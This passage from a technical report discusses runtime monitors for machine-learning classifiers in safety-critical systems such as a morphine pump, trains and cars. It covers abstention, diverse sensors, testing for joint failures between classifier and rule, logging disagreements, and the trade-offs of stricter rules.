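| Attacks | Confidence below a tuned threshold | 12.33% | 3.90% | 9.71% | 87% |
| Attacks | Tuned threshold or unusual input | 12.33% | 2.25% | 24.45% | 41% |
| Leaks | Unusual input | 12.57% | 0.12% | 12.53% | 99% |

The 80% threshold was almost useless because the classifier assigned high confidence to nearly all its mistakes. The strictest method for attacks removed more than four-fifths of the errors but withheld almost a quarter of all answers, most of which would have been right. The leak detector did much better, probably because most of its errors were on the one kind of leak it had never encountered.

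Abstaining helps only if the rest of the system can stay safe without an answer. Zoppi and colleagues note that railway systems often treat prolonged silence from a component as a fault and stop, which suits an abstaining classifier. A car may have to brake or ask the driver to take over, and an aircraft needs another way to keep flying safely.

When the morphine pump's classifier is too uncertain to answer, the safest response might be to withhold the dose and call a nurse. If a patient made 40 requests a day and the classifier gave no answer to a quarter of them, the nurse would get 10 calls a day from that patient alone. Busy nurses might start approving doses without checking, and the calls would then no longer protect patients.

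Abstaining may also remove only errors that the rule already catches. In the earlier pump example, the rule caught 1,989 of the classifier's 2,990 errors. If the classifier withheld exactly those 1,989 answers, its error rate would fall by about two-thirds, but the 1,001 joint failures would remain. Developers therefore need to measure how often the classifier abstains on cases the rule misses.

### Different sensors

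If the classifier and the rule use different sensors, one false reading is less likely to mislead both. A classifier that relies on a pulse oximeter may miss low oxygen in a patient with dark skin. Skin colour doesn't affect a rule based on carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, although that measurement can fail in other ways, such as when a tube slips out of place.

The best second sensor is one that works well where the first works badly. Suppose a train meets half its obstacles by day and half by night. An ordinary camera misses 1% by day and 10% by night, and a thermal camera misses 10% by day, when the ground is warm, and 1% by night. Each misses 5.5% overall. If their misses are independent within each period, the two together miss

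0.5 × 1% × 10% + 0.5 × 10% × 1% = 0.1%

Two ordinary cameras would miss about 0.5%, five times as many, even if their misses were also independent within each period.

Jackson and colleagues showed that LiDAR can help a monitor reject a false lane line. Sunlight reflected from a concrete barrier can look like a painted line to a camera, and appears to have misled a Tesla this way. The researchers imitated this by raising one of two strips of tape onto a platform. From the car's position, the strips looked like a normal lane. A monitor that also used LiDAR rejected them because one strip was not on the ground. However, the monitor relied on the main software's calculation of where the ground was, and nothing checked that calculation, so an error in it could mislead the monitor.

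Different sensors can also fail for the same reason. Heavy snow can affect both cameras and LiDAR, and a knock can move both if they share a mounting. A second sensor costs money, needs calibration and may cause more false interventions. If either of two sensors can stop a train, and each does so wrongly once in 1,000 journeys, false stops nearly double compared with using one sensor.

Nor does a separate sensor keep coverage from falling when the classifier changes, as Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car showed.

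### Testing the pair and logging disagreements

Retraining the classifier can undo any of these measures, and repeating the joint tests each time takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that the rule and the classifier fail together on no more than one demand in 100,000, the pump's manufacturer would need about 300,000 randomly chosen demands without a joint failure. If it retrains the classifier every month, it would need about 3.6 million demands a year.

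Testing hard cases directly requires far fewer tests than sampling demands at random. If 1% of demands are hard, a joint failure on one hard demand in 1,000 adds only one in 100,000 to the overall rate. The manufacturer can test for a joint failure rate this low with about 3,000 hard cases. The original pump's classifier and rule fail together on 10% of hard demands, so 30 hard cases would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one joint failure, compared with 63% for 1,000 random demands.

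The saving depends on knowing which demands are hard. Ordinary demands still need separate tests, and the hard set won't include kinds of danger that nobody has recognised. Developers also can't keep adjusting the model until it passes the same 3,000 cases, because it may learn those cases without improving on others. They need a supply of new cases, and collecting them may be the most expensive part for a rare group of patients.

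Logs from normal use can help find new hard cases. Most systems record when the rule overrides the classifier. They should also record when the classifier advises against a dose that the rule would allow. The classifier may be wrong, or it may have found a frail patient in the rule's blind spot. Torens and colleagues report that EASA's guidance requires a way to record the data needed to explain an AI system's behaviour afterwards. Disagreements between the rule and the classifier would be a useful part of that record.

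It is tempting to use the disagreements to estimate how many dangers both parts missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals two surveys failed to find. In the pump example, only the rule caught 1,989 dangers, only the classifier caught 4,989, and both caught 992,021. The method gives

1,989 × 4,989 / 992,021 ≈ 10 missed by both

The true number is 1,001. The method assumes that the two parts fail independently, so it is wrong exactly when they share a blind spot. The hospital still needs a separate check, such as a review of randomly chosen doses, to find dangers that neither part detected.

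### More cautious rules

A more cautious rule shrinks the blind spot itself, so it protects people however the classifier changes. It also needs no new technology, but it causes more false interventions. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a car that uses a simple laser sensor for emergency braking. The sensor can't distinguish a pedestrian, for whom the car should stop, from a moving vehicle, for which it may only need to slow a little. Stopping for everything would make the car much less useful.

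Suppose the pump gives 1,000 doses that bring the hourly total to between 4 and 6 milligrams, and 50 of them are dangerous because the patient is frail. Lowering the limit from 6 milligrams to 4 would block all 1,000. It would prevent 50 overdoses but leave patients in pain 950 times, or 19 times for every overdose prevented.

The manufacturer could apply the lower limit only to patients above a certain age or below a certain weight. Suppose these patients receive 150 of the doses, including 40 of the dangerous ones. The rule would then prevent 40 overdoses and refuse 110 safe doses, fewer than three for each overdose prevented. It would still be short enough to review in an afternoon, but it would depend on someone entering the patient's age and weight correctly.

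The other 10 dangerous doses would go to frail patients whose age and weight look normal. If the classifier also relies on age and weight to recognise frailty, it will probably miss these patients too.
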